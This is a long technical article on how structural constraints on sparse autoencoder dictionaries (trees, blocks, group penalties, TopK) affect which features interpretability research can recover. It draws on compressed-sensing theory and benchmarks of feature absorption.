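# How structural constraints on sparse dictionaries affect which features interpretability can find

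## Sparse dictionaries and what it means to constrain one

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal quantities. In a language model, these are mainly *activation vectors*. At every layer, the network holds a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and later layers compute from that list. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, so many researchers look for directions instead. They assume that a network represents a concept such as "this text is in French" by adding a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how strongly the concept is present. A *sparse dictionary* is a learned collection of such directions, together with a procedure that rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of only a few of them.

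Most dictionaries are flat lists of directions. Some designers instead arrange the directions in a tree, sort them into groups or build them out of shared parts. Each of these structures makes some sums impossible to write exactly, and this affects which concepts a researcher can find.

### More concepts than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. A language model has to represent far more concepts than that, which it can do if their directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks stored more features than they had dimensions, with some interference between them, when each feature was present on few inputs. Researchers call this *superposition*.

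Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out the limits of superposition. They write an activation as $x = \sum_i z_i a_i$, where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $a_i$ its direction, and let at most $k$ of the $m$ features be nonzero at once. If any two directions have an inner product below $\epsilon/k$, a readout along one direction picks up at most $\epsilon$ of interference from the others. Random directions achieve this once the number of dimensions $d$ is of order $k^2 \log m$, so the number of features can grow exponentially with $d$. The required number of dimensions also grows as $k^2$, which they show is nearly unavoidable for linear readouts. Superposition therefore works because few features are active at a time, and a method for undoing it can use the same sparsity.

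### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small model that learns to rebuild activation vectors. The version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, has become a standard baseline. For an activation $x$ with $d$ entries and a dictionary of $F$ units, it consists of an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

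The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has one row per unit and gives each unit a score. TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining score by the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and adds up the results; $b$ is a learned offset. Each unit is a *latent*, its value in $z$ is its activation, and its column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its *atom*. The atoms together form the dictionary. Instead of using TopK, older SAEs set negative scores to zero and added a penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ to the loss. Gao and colleagues point out that this penalty, which favours sparse codes, also shrinks every activation towards zero.

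A small example shows the steps. Let activations have three entries and the dictionary four latents, with these atoms:

- latent 1, "numbered list": $(1, 0, 0)$
- latent 2, "formal tone": $(0, 1, 0)$
- latent 3, "French": $(0, 0, 1)$
- latent 4, "contract": $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$

Suppose the offset is zero, the encoder rows equal the atoms, and $K = 2$. A French contract might produce the activation $x = (1.2, 1.6, 3.0)$, which is three times the French atom plus twice the contract atom. The encoder's scores are 1.2, 1.6, 3.0 and 2.0. Latents 1 and 2 score above zero only because the contract direction overlaps with theirs. TopK removes this cross-talk and leaves $z = (0, 0, 3.0, 2.0)$, from which the decoder rebuilds $x$ exactly. Without TopK, the decoder would use all four scores and produce $(2.4, 3.2, 3.0)$, with a squared error of 4.

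The set of active latents on an input, here $\{3, 4\}$, is the *support*. Two latents in the same support *co-activate*. The average size of the support over many inputs is *L0*, which TopK fixes at $K$ (strictly, at no more than $K$ if some of the kept scores are zero). The usual measure of reconstruction is *explained variance*,

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)},$$

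which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a model that always predicts the average activation.

A dictionary with high explained variance at a low L0 is not necessarily meaningful. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with $K = 1$, which could have an atom at every point of the space and so reconstruct every point without revealing anything.

### Splitting and absorption

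Trained dictionaries have two well-known faults in how their latents divide up concepts. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied both with a simple concept, the first letter of a word. It mostly used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

*Feature splitting* occurs when several latents each represent part of what a reader would regard as one concept. In a Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for those beginning with an uppercase "L". They regard this as mostly harmless because a researcher can still recognise both latents.

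*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. In another dictionary, a latent that seemed to detect words beginning with S stayed at zero on "short". A latent specific to "short" was active instead, and its atom contained a component of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues set this second latent to zero, the model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. Zeroing it had no significant effect if they removed that component beforehand. The latent for "short" was therefore also representing that the word starts with S.

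The demand for sparsity causes feature absorption. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", so that the word "short" gives the activation $w_1 + w_2$. A dictionary with the atoms $w_1$ and $w_2$ needs two active latents to reconstruct this activation, but a dictionary with the atoms $w_1$ and $w_1 + w_2$ reconstructs it just as well with one, provided that its first latent turns off on "short". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuous family of solutions between these two. As the narrow atom, for "short", includes more of $w_1$, the activation of the broad latent, for "starts with S", falls from 1 to 0 on that word. The sparsity penalty falls with it, while the reconstruction stays perfect. Chanin and colleagues saw the effect in a toy experiment with four features. Their SAE recovered all four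 when the features occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with a second, broader one, the narrow feature's latent absorbed the broad feature, and the broad feature's own latent stayed off whenever the narrow feature was present.

The standard measure of absorption comes from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs.

1. For each letter, train a linear classifier (a *probe*) on the model's own activations to predict whether a token begins with that letter. The probe's direction $p$ serves as the ground truth.
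2. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the single latent that best predicts the letter, and add another whenever it raises the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, by more than 0.03. This step allows for splitting, so that a split concept does not count as an absorbed one.
3. On each test token that the probe classifies correctly, add up how much the main latents contribute along $p$ (call this $M$), and how much other latents contribute along $p$ (call this $A$).
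4. If $M$ falls short of the activation's own component along $p$ and other latents make up part of the gap, the token's score is $A/(A+M)$. Otherwise it is zero. The result is the average over tokens.

If the main latents contribute 2 units and others contribute 6, the token scores 0.75. The word "short" in the example above would score 1, because its main latent is off. The original metric of Chanin and colleagues counted only complete cases like this one, and only when one absorbing latent was dominant. It also relied on zeroing latents, which stops working in later layers once the model has moved the letter information to another token.

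Absorption figures from different papers are comparable only if their settings agree. The settings listed by Karvonen and colleagues let every other latent with a positive contribution count towards $A$. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 to the probe, and reports complete absorption separately. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured the noise in six SAEBench metrics but left out absorption, on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific failure and does not measure general quality. The absorption test covers spelling, which has perfect labels and an obvious hierarchy, and how far the results carry over to vaguer concepts is an open question.

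### Where structure can enter

A designer can impose structure at four points in the SAE equations.

One option is to constrain the encoder. In a flat SAE, each latent has its own row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces KronSAE, which instead computes many scores from a smaller number of shared factors.

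A constraint can also restrict the allowed supports, meaning the combinations of latents that the selection step may return. A tree constraint lets a narrow latent be active only when its broader parent is active, an idea behind hierarchical designs such as *Tree SAE* (2026). The Switch SAE routes each input to some groups of latents and leaves the others off.

Constraints can also apply to the atoms. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues that kept every atom's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. This and two related controls reached about 0.87 on a standard interpretability score, compared with 0.90 for ordinary training, so severely restricting the atoms can leave that score almost unchanged.

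Finally, a constraint can enter through the training loss. The Matryoshka SAE, for instance, requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without help from the rest, which encourages that part to learn broad concepts. Shi and colleagues report that on Gemma-2-2B, this cut first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at equal sparsity and lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

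A design choice in one part of a sparse dictionary often affects another. For example, if a latent's score is the product of two factors that must both be positive, the encoder's form already restricts the supports.

It matters whether the structure is a hard constraint or a soft preference. A *hard constraint* holds on every input. TopK with $K = 2$ never returns three active latents, even for an activation that contains three concepts, and further training doesn't change that. A *soft preference* only penalizes deviation. The older $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ penalty discourages a third latent but permits it if it improves reconstruction enough. Matryoshka training is also soft, because it doesn't forbid any set of active latents. Soft preferences can still cause problems. For example, absorption arises under an ordinary sparsity penalty, even though no rule prevents the broad and the narrow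 latent from being active together.

### Three ways to hide a concept

The French contract shows what can go wrong. Suppose the network's activation stays the same and only the dictionary changes.

| Dictionary | Support | Activations | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, as before | {3, 4} | 3.0 and 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6, 3.0) | 0 |
| "French" and "contract" may not co-activate | {2, 3} | 1.6 and 3.0 | (0, 1.6, 3.0) | 1.44 |
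| "French" and "contract" must have equal strength | {3, 4} | 2.5 and 2.5 | (1.5, 2.0, 2.5) | 0.50 |
| No "contract" atom | {2, 3} | 1.6 and 3.0 | (0, 1.6, 3.0) | 1.44 |

If the architecture prevents the "French" and "contract" latents from activating together, then $\{3, 4\}$ is an *excluded combination*. The encoder uses the next-best latent instead, so a researcher who reads the support sees a formal French text rather than a French contract. The contract latent still activates on English contracts, so testing it on English text would not reveal the problem.

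If the architecture ties the two strengths together, the support is correct but the values are wrong. The contract latent is 2.5 when the true strength is 2.0. This error matters little for identifying which concepts are present, but it would cause a false alarm in a monitor with a threshold of 2.2.

If no atom points towards "contract", the dictionary misses the concept on every input. On the French contract, the result is the same as for the excluded combination, including the error. We can distinguish the two cases only on other inputs. For example, on an English contract with activation $(1.2, 1.6, 0)$, the contract latent has the highest score if it exists.

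Explained variance is a poor way to detect any of this. The error of 1.44 is about 11 percent of the squared length of $x$, which is 13. If one activation in a thousand is a French contract and all activations are of similar size, the exclusion lowers the overall explained variance by roughly 0.0001. Explained variance can even fail to reveal that a dictionary lacks atoms for almost all the features. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues in which the data contained 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common SAE variants explained about 67 percent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A TopK SAE on data of the same kind recovered 99.9 percent of them, so the task was feasible.

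### Why designers add structure anyway

One reason to constrain a dictionary is to reduce computation. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and found that larger language models need larger dictionaries for the same reconstruction error. Even at that size, the decoder needs little computation because it only adds up $K$ atoms. But the encoder has to score all $F$ latents before TopK can select $K$ of them, which takes about $F \times d$ multiplications per token. With 16 million latents, an illustrative $d$ of 4,096 and $K = 32$, the encoder does some 65 billion multiplications and the decoder about 130,000. Shared factors or routing let the encoder avoid most of this work.

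The other reason is that a flat list does not show how concepts relate. Kurochkin and colleagues object that language is full of hierarchy and regular co-activation, but a flat list leaves both to emerge by chance in training or to be worked out afterwards. Absorption supports this objection, and Karvonen and colleagues found that it worsens as flat dictionaries grow. Chanin and colleagues, who worry about its effect on latents meant to track bias or deception, list structured forms of sparsity among the possible remedies.

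The two reasons require different evidence. An encoder designed to use less compute succeeds if the dictionary remains as good as a flat one of the same size. A dictionary meant to show how concepts are related must impose relations that exist in the network, or it will show its designer's assumptions instead.

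## What compressed sensing says about restricting the allowed supports

The problem that an SAE solves for each activation is older than SAEs. *Compressed sensing*, a branch of signal processing, studies how to recover a sparse vector from a small number of linear measurements. An engineer takes $d$ measurements of an unknown vector $z$ that has $F$ entries, with $F$ much larger than $d$:

$$x = Az .$$

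The engineer knows the matrix $A$ and knows that at most $K$ entries of $z$ are nonzero. Since there are fewer equations than unknowns, infinitely many vectors $z$ give the same $x$, and only the sparsity assumption can single one out. In an SAE, $x$ is the activation vector, the columns of $A$ are the atoms and $z$ is the code. Engineers can take more measurements when recovery fails, but interpretability researchers cannot, because the network's width fixes $d$.

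Compressed sensing researchers later studied what changes if only some supports can occur. They estimated how much a correct restriction helps and how much a wrong one reduces accuracy.

### When the activation determines the code

If every set of $2K$ atoms is linearly independent, no two codes with $K$ nonzero entries each can give the same activation, as Duarte and Eldar explain in their survey *Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011). If two different codes did, $A$ times their difference would be zero. That difference has at most $2K$ nonzero entries, so some set of $2K$ atoms would have to be linearly dependent.

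The dictionary from the French contract example fails this test for $K = 2$ because its atoms for "numbered list", "formal tone" and "contract" lie in one plane. So the activation $(1.2, 1.6, 0)$ can be read either as twice the contract atom or as a numbered list of strength 1.2 in a formal tone of strength 1.6. A rule that forbids "numbered list" and "formal tone" from co-activating leaves only the first reading. This removes an ambiguity if the network never represents those two concepts together, but otherwise it causes some formal numbered lists to be misread as contracts.

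Checking every set of $2K$ atoms is infeasible for a large dictionary. A cheaper test uses the *mutual coherence*, the largest overlap between any two atoms. For atoms of unit length it is

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} \lvert \langle a_i, a_j \rangle \rvert .$$

Duarte and Eldar give the guarantee that standard algorithms recover every code with

$$K < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

This condition is demanding. In the earlier example of 16 million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the lowest possible coherence is about 1/64, which would guarantee recovery of up to 32 active latents. Random directions have a coherence of about 0.13, which guarantees recovery of only four. Feature absorption raises coherence further. The atom for "starts with S" and an atom for "short" that has fully absorbed it have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so the guarantee covers only one active latent.

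The *restricted isometry property* gives stronger results. A matrix has this property, with constant $\delta$ between 0 and 1, if

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \lVert Az \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert_2^2$$

for every $z$ with at most $K$ nonzero entries. In words, $A$ nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector. When the property holds for $2K$ entries, $A$ also nearly preserves the distance between any two $K$-sparse codes, so codes that are far apart cannot produce almost the same activation. This makes recovery tolerant of noise.

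A random matrix has the restricted isometry property with high probability once $d$ is of order $K \log(F/K)$. For 16 million latents and $K = 32$, this is about 420, before a constant factor. Guarantees based on coherence require $d$ to grow as $K^2$, the same growth that Garg and colleagues found for linear readouts. Compressed sensing algorithms can work in fewer dimensions because they solve for all the active entries jointly. Checking whether a given matrix has the property is computationally intractable in general.

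Recovery algorithms come in two main kinds. One kind minimizes $\lVert z \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$, among all codes that reproduce $x$. The other kind is greedy, such as *orthogonal matching pursuit*, which picks the atom that correlates best with $x$, fits its strength by least squares, subtracts the result and repeats the search on what remains.

### Fewer supports need fewer measurements

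*Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues, 2008) develops a theory for codes whose supports must come from a list of $m$ allowed supports, each with $K$ entries. The codes that are zero outside a given support form a $K$-dimensional subspace, so the allowed codes form a *union of subspaces*. Ordinary sparsity is the special case in which the list contains all $\binom{F}{K}$ possible supports.

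The restricted isometry property now only has to hold for the allowed codes. According to a theorem by Blumensath and Davies that Baraniuk and colleagues use, a random matrix has this weaker property with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$ if

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{2}{c\,\delta^2}\left(\ln(2m) + K \ln\frac{12}{\delta} + t\right),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The term $\ln(2m)$ is the cost of finding out which support is active. The term $K \ln(12/\delta)$ is the cost of determining the $K$ values once the support is known. A restriction on the supports reduces only the first of these costs.

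A tree shows how large the reduction can be. Arrange 1,023 latents in a full binary tree with ten levels, and allow only *rooted subtrees*, in which every latent other than the root comes with its parent. The number of rooted subtrees with $K$ nodes is the Catalan number

$$\frac{1}{K+1}\binom{2K}{K},$$

as long as the tree is deep enough for every shape to fit. Ten levels are enough for ten nodes, and the formula gives 16,796 supports. Without the tree rule there are about $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten latents out of 1,023. Naming one of these takes about 78 bits, while naming a subtree takes about 14.

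The tree rule reduces the required number of measurements by 43 percent, much less than this comparison suggests. With $\delta = 0.1$, the values contribute $10 \ln 120 \approx 48$ to the bound. The supports contribute about 55 without the tree rule and 10 with it, so the total drops from about 103 to 58. The reduction grows with the size of the dictionary, because doubling $F$ increases the number of measurements needed to identify an unrestricted support but adds no new rooted subtrees of ten nodes. Tree-sparse codes need on the order of $K$ measurements, whatever the size of the dictionary.

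Block sparsity, in which the code uses or drops fixed groups of latents as a whole, has a similar effect. If $B$ of $G$ blocks are active and each contains $J$ latents, Baraniuk and colleagues find that the number of measurements required is of order $JB + B\log(G/B)$, compared with $JB\log(G/B)$ for ordinary sparsity. One of their test signals had 4,096 entries in 64 blocks, of which six were active. There are about 75 million ways to choose six blocks, so specifying the choice takes about 26 bits, whereas specifying any 384 individual entries would take about 1,830. The block-based algorithm recovered the signal from 960 measurements, while the standard one produced spurious entries and shrank the real ones.

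The bound depends on how many supports a rule allows, not which ones. Suppose 1,020 latents form 204 blocks of five, with two blocks active at a time. This gives 20,706 supports, also about 14 bits, so the theory predicts nearly the same benefit as for the tree. But the two rules exclude very different combinations. The tree lets a latent be active without most of its siblings and cousins, while the block rule requires all five latents in a block to be active together. The block rule also lets any two blocks co-activate, however unrelated they are. A designer therefore needs knowledge of the data to choose between the rules.

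Restrictions can also be combined. *Forest Sparsity for Multi-channel Compressive Sensing* (Chen, Li and Huang, 2013) considers $T$ related signals, such as the colour channels of an image, each with $K$ active entries out of $F$.

| Assumption about the supports | Order of measurements needed for all $T$ signals |
|---|---|
| Sparse only | $TK + TK\log(F/K)$ |
| All signals share one support | $TK + K\log(F/K)$ |
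| Each support is a subtree | $TK + T\log(F/K)$ |
| All signals share one subtree | $TK + \log(F/K)$ |

Their bound for trees is slightly looser than Baraniuk and colleagues' because it keeps a logarithmic term. In every row, recovery still requires enough measurements to determine the $TK$ values.

### What the restriction did in experiments

To use an allowed list in practice, Baraniuk and colleagues changed one step of existing greedy algorithms. The simplest is *iterative hard thresholding*, which starts from $z = 0$ and repeats

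$$z \leftarrow T_K\big(z + A^\top(x - Az)\big).$$

The part in brackets corrects the current code using the remaining error, and $T_K$ keeps the $K$ entries of largest magnitude. The structured version replaces $T_K$ with a step that finds the closest allowed code. They made the same change to CoSaMP, a greedy method that also refits the values by least squares in every round.

The main tests used wavelets, which describe a signal at a series of scales from coarse to fine. A sudden jump in the signal produces large coefficients at the same place on every scale, and these form a branch of a tree, so the tree rule has a physical justification. On a standard test signal of length 1,024 with only 80 measurements, tree-based CoSaMP had a normalized error of 0.037, compared with 0.036 for the best possible tree approximation of the same size. With iterative hard thresholding, the tree rule reduced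 the error from 0.627 to 0.080.

In a larger simulation with 500 trials per setting, the tree-based method recovered signals almost perfectly from $3K$ measurements, while ordinary CoSaMP needed $5K$. This 40 percent reduction is close to the estimate from the bound. However, Baraniuk and colleagues first replaced each test signal with its best tree approximation, so the data matched the constraint exactly.

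The tree rule also helped with real photographs, which fit the tree only approximately. In an example from Duarte and Eldar, tree-based CoSaMP recovered a 512-by-512 image from 40,000 random measurements with a signal-to-noise ratio of 22.6 decibels, against 17.45 for the standard method. Its squared error was therefore less than a third of the standard method's.

### Penalties that switch off whole groups

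A designer can also obtain structured supports by adding a penalty to the reconstruction loss. The *group lasso* divides the latents into separate groups and penalizes

$$\Omega(z) = \sum_{g} \lVert z_g \rVert_2 ,$$

where $z_g$ contains the activations in group $g$. Between groups, this acts like the $\ell_1$ penalty and pushes weak groups to exactly zero. Within an active group it creates no pressure towards further zeros. The resulting supports are unions of complete groups.

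When groups overlap, the set of inactive latents is a union of groups with probability one, as Jenatton, Audibert and Bach (2009) proved in *Structured Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms*. The support consists of the remaining latents. Suppose four latents stand in a row and the groups are all the unbroken stretches that include one end of the row but not both. Switching off the groups $\{1\}$ and $\{4\}$ leaves the support $\{2, 3\}$. The support $\{1, 4\}$ is excluded because it would require switching off exactly $\{2, 3\}$, which is not a union of groups. Of the 15 possible nonempty supports, the penalty permits only the ten unbroken stretches. On a two-dimensional grid, a similar choice of groups permits only rectangles, an example that *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) also uses.

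Jacob and colleagues introduced another kind of penalty with overlapping groups, under which the active latents tend to form a union of groups. *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (2011) warns that the two kinds serve different purposes, although both are called structured sparsity. A small example with the latents "French", "contract" and "poem" shows the difference, where one group contains "French" and "contract" and another contains "French" and "poem".

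| Penalty | Nonempty supports it permits |
|---|---|
| Inactive latents form a union of groups | contract alone; poem alone; all three |
| Active latents form a union of groups | French and contract; French and poem; all three |

The first penalty excludes French contracts, while the second excludes contracts in any other language. Which combinations a dictionary excludes therefore depends on the penalty as well as the groups.

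Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, used a penalty of the first kind to impose a tree. Each latent forms a group with all its descendants. Setting a group to zero removes a branch, and the latents that remain form a rooted subtree. If an algorithm finds the exact minimum, the supports obey the tree rule almost as strictly as under a hard constraint, even though the penalty looks like a soft preference.

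The tests of the tree penalty used simple Haar wavelets on 12 standard images with added noise. Image quality is measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better.

| Noise level | Ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty | Tree penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.52 | 35.89 | 0.37 |
| 25 | 25.30 | 26.41 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 19.43 | 20.97 | 1.54 |

The gain corresponds to roughly 8 percent less squared error at the lowest noise level and 30 percent less at the highest. A correct assumption about structure helps more when the data are less informative, because in a nearly clean image the coefficients that matter are already easy to identify.

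### When the true support is not allowed

A *mismatch* occurs when the real support is missing from the allowed list. Baraniuk and colleagues show that small violations do limited damage. If the true code needs a slightly larger allowed support than the algorithm assumes, the error after $i$ rounds of structured CoSaMP is at most

$$2^{-i}\lVert z \rVert_2 + C\,\lVert z - z_K \rVert_2 + 15\,\lVert n \rVert_2 .$$

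Here $z_K$ is the closest allowed code, $n$ is the measurement noise and $C$ is a constant that depends on the matrix. The first term vanishes as the algorithm runs, leaving the second, which is proportional to the part of the code outside the constraint.

If a code severely violates the structure, the guarantee again requires on the order of $K\log(F/K)$ measurements, so the restriction no longer reduces the number needed. Even with that many measurements, the guarantee only bounds the error by a constant multiple of $\lVert z - z_K \rVert_2$, which may be large. Taking more measurements cannot recover a combination that the algorithm is not allowed to return.

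In the tree of 1,023 latents, a latent at the bottom level needs all nine of its ancestors in the support, even if their values are zero, so it uses the entire budget of $K = 10$. Any two bottom latents need at least 11 places. Suppose the true code consists of two of them, with strengths 3 and 2. Ordinary sparsity represents this code exactly, using two of the ten places. The closest tree-sparse code keeps the stronger latent and loses the weaker one, which accounts for 4/13, or 31 percent, of the true code's squared length. As with the French contract, the loss occurs only on inputs that contain both latents.

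Penalties without a fixed budget tend to make the opposite error, selecting too many latents. Jenatton, Audibert and Bach show that when the true support isn't allowed, their method can at best recover its *hull*, the smallest allowed support that contains it. If latents are arranged in a row and only unbroken stretches are allowed, a true support of $\{2, 5\}$ has the hull $\{2, 3, 4, 5\}$, so latents 3 and 4 become active although their concepts are absent. They warn about this with an example of two latents, where the groups allow latent 1 only together with latent 2. If only latent 1 is truly active, the method selects both, and they concede that such a result may be irrelevant.

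They measured this effect in a simulation with 400 variables in a row. The hull always had 24 variables, but the number of truly active ones varied. With 250 to 1,000 observations, the structured method predicted better than the ordinary lasso (linear regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty) unless too many variables in the hull were inactive, in which case the lasso had an advantage. The structured method's error hardly depended on how many were active, because it had to estimate the whole hull in any case. When all groups had equal weights, the structured method performed poorly and tended to select every variable, even if the true support was an allowed one.

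The likely errors in a support therefore depend on the design. A hard constraint with a fixed budget can miss a concept that is present, while an overlapping-group penalty can add a spurious one.

### What does not carry over to sparse autoencoders

These results assume that someone knows the right structure in advance. For wavelets, the structure comes from the physics of edges. Nobody has a comparable reason to place a "contract" feature under a "formal tone" feature in a tree, or to put it in a block with four particular neighbours.

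The guarantees also concern random matrices, which have no relation to the codes they measure. An SAE learns its atoms from the data, and nothing in training ensures restricted isometry. Absorption even rewards overlap between atoms. (Dictionaries whose atoms are Kronecker products have coherence properties of their own.)

Training can also avoid the reconstruction error of an excluded combination by changing the dictionary's atoms. If "French" and "contract" are not allowed to activate together, training can create a new atom in the direction $(1.2, 1.6, 3.0)$ for French contracts. That single latent then reconstructs the earlier example perfectly, but the latents for "French" and "contract" both stay off. The mismatch bound would not detect this, because it covers only reconstruction error.

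Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues see it as an advantage that atoms can adapt. They argue that the elements of a learned dictionary "self-organize" to match the tree, and they report better reconstruction of image patches as a result. For interpretability, this adaptability is a reason for caution, because if atoms adapt to whatever tree the designer supplies, a good fit after training is weak evidence that the network's own concepts form that tree.

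Another gap is that the guarantees apply to algorithms that repeatedly correct their estimates, while a TopK encoder makes a single pass. If the encoder rows equal the atoms, TopK does the first round of iterative hard thresholding, except that it ignores negative scores, and then stops. In the example dictionary, an English contract, $x = (1.2, 1.6, 0)$, scores highest on "contract" (2.0) and "formal tone" (1.6). With $K = 2$, TopK keeps both and reconstructs $(1.2, 3.2, 0)$, with a squared error of 2.56. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks "contract", subtracts its contribution, finds nothing left and stops with no error.

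Training can change the encoder rows, but it cannot fully solve this problem. The contract atom is a positive mixture of the atoms for "numbered list" and "formal tone", so any encoder row that scores contracts positively must also score plain numbered lists or plain formal texts positively. The encoder computes all its scores in a single multiplication, so it cannot subtract one atom's contribution before scoring the next.

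Tree penalties can also fail to enforce the tree rule when activations must be non-negative. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues note that this constraint can itself set some entries of the code to zero, and the support may then break the rule. A parent whose best value would be negative becomes zero while its child stays active. SAE activations are normally non-negative, so a designer who wants a strict tree has to build it into the selection step.

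Restrictions can also correct the low-compute encoder's errors, a benefit that the theory leaves out. A rule that keeps "numbered list" and "formal tone" off whenever "contract" is active would correct the encoding of the English contract above by blocking the false second activation. A better solver would not have needed the rule. The rule would also hide formal tone in a contract where the network does represent it separately.

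## What an unstructured dictionary already assumes

A flat SAE has no tree or blocks, but its nonlinearity, sparsity constraint and (usually) non-negative activations each make some arrangements of concepts hard or impossible to find. A structured dictionary may therefore miss a concept for reasons other than its structure.

### The encoder determines where a latent can fire

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, start from the encoder's nonlinearity. The encoder first computes a vector of scores $v$ from the activation. In the common SAE designs, the nonlinearity then replaces $v$ with the nearest point in a fixed constraint set $S$:

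$$g(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \lVert \pi - v \rVert_2^2 .$$

For TopK, $S$ contains the non-negative vectors with at most $K$ nonzero entries. The French contract had the scores $(1.2, 1.6, 3.0, 2.0)$, so with $K = 2$ the nearest vector in $S$ is $(0, 0, 3.0, 2.0)$, at a squared distance of 4. For ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, $S$ contains all non-negative vectors. JumpReLU sets scores below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. It is the sum of a shifted ReLU and a step function, and the step function is a shifted projection onto vectors of zeros and ones.

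The nonlinearity determines the shape of the region where a latent fires. A ReLU latent fires wherever its own score is positive, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU only moves that boundary. A single latent of either type can therefore isolate a concept only if the concept is *linearly separable*, meaning a flat boundary divides it from everything else.

A TopK latent fires where its score is among the $K$ largest. Moving an activation twice as far from the offset $b$ in the same direction doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged. Whether a latent fires therefore depends on the activation's direction from $b$, not on its distance, and the region where it fires consists of wedges that start at $b$. TopK also lets the same number of latents fire on every input, regardless of how many dimensions a concept varies along.

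| Nonlinearity | Region where a latent fires | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Linearly separable |
| TopK | Wedges starting at the offset | Separated by angle, with equal numbers of dimensions |

Suppose a network represents mild, moderate and strong anger at positions 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. No ReLU latent can fire on moderate anger alone, because any boundary that includes position 2 also includes 1 or 3. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that one ReLU latent can isolate a concept if and only if the convex hull of its examples (the smallest convex region that contains them) does not touch the convex hull of all other examples.

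Several latents together can isolate a concept that a single latent cannot. If one fires above 1.5 and another below 2.5, both are active only on moderate anger, at position 2. This works whenever the convex hull of the concept's examples contains no other examples. It fails for "mild or strong but not moderate", because that hull includes position 2. These results describe which regions are possible, and training may not find them.

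### Tests on clusters, grammar and images

To test linear separability, Hindupur and colleagues placed six clusters of points in a plane, one every 60 degrees, at alternating distances of 1 and 3 from the centre. Each cluster stood for a concept. A straight line can separate a far cluster from the other five, but not a near one, because the near clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the far ones. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on a far cluster and at most 0.5 on a near one. A latent that fires on a near cluster and both its far neighbours would score 0.5. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both kinds.

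Low reconstruction error did not mean that a dictionary had found the clusters. TopK had the lowest error in the denser settings because it used two latents as coordinate axes for the whole plane, but neither latent identified a cluster.

A second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when $K$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the clusters with more dimensions and reached 80 percent for nearly all of them.

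They also designed an alternative, SpaDE, which scores an activation by its squared distance from learned points and forces the code to sum to 1. Its best latents had an F1 score of 1 on both near and far clusters. They then compared the four designs on two trained networks:

- **A two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar.** SpaDE's best latents identified parts of speech perfectly. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their best sparsity level differed between parts of speech. TopK needed a different $K$ for each part of speech to bring the error below 5 percent.
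- **The image model DINOv2, on ten classes of photographs.** With 200 latents per SAE, SpaDE had the best class-specific latents and reached an F1 score of 1 on four classes. In the other designs, latents associated with different classes often fired together.

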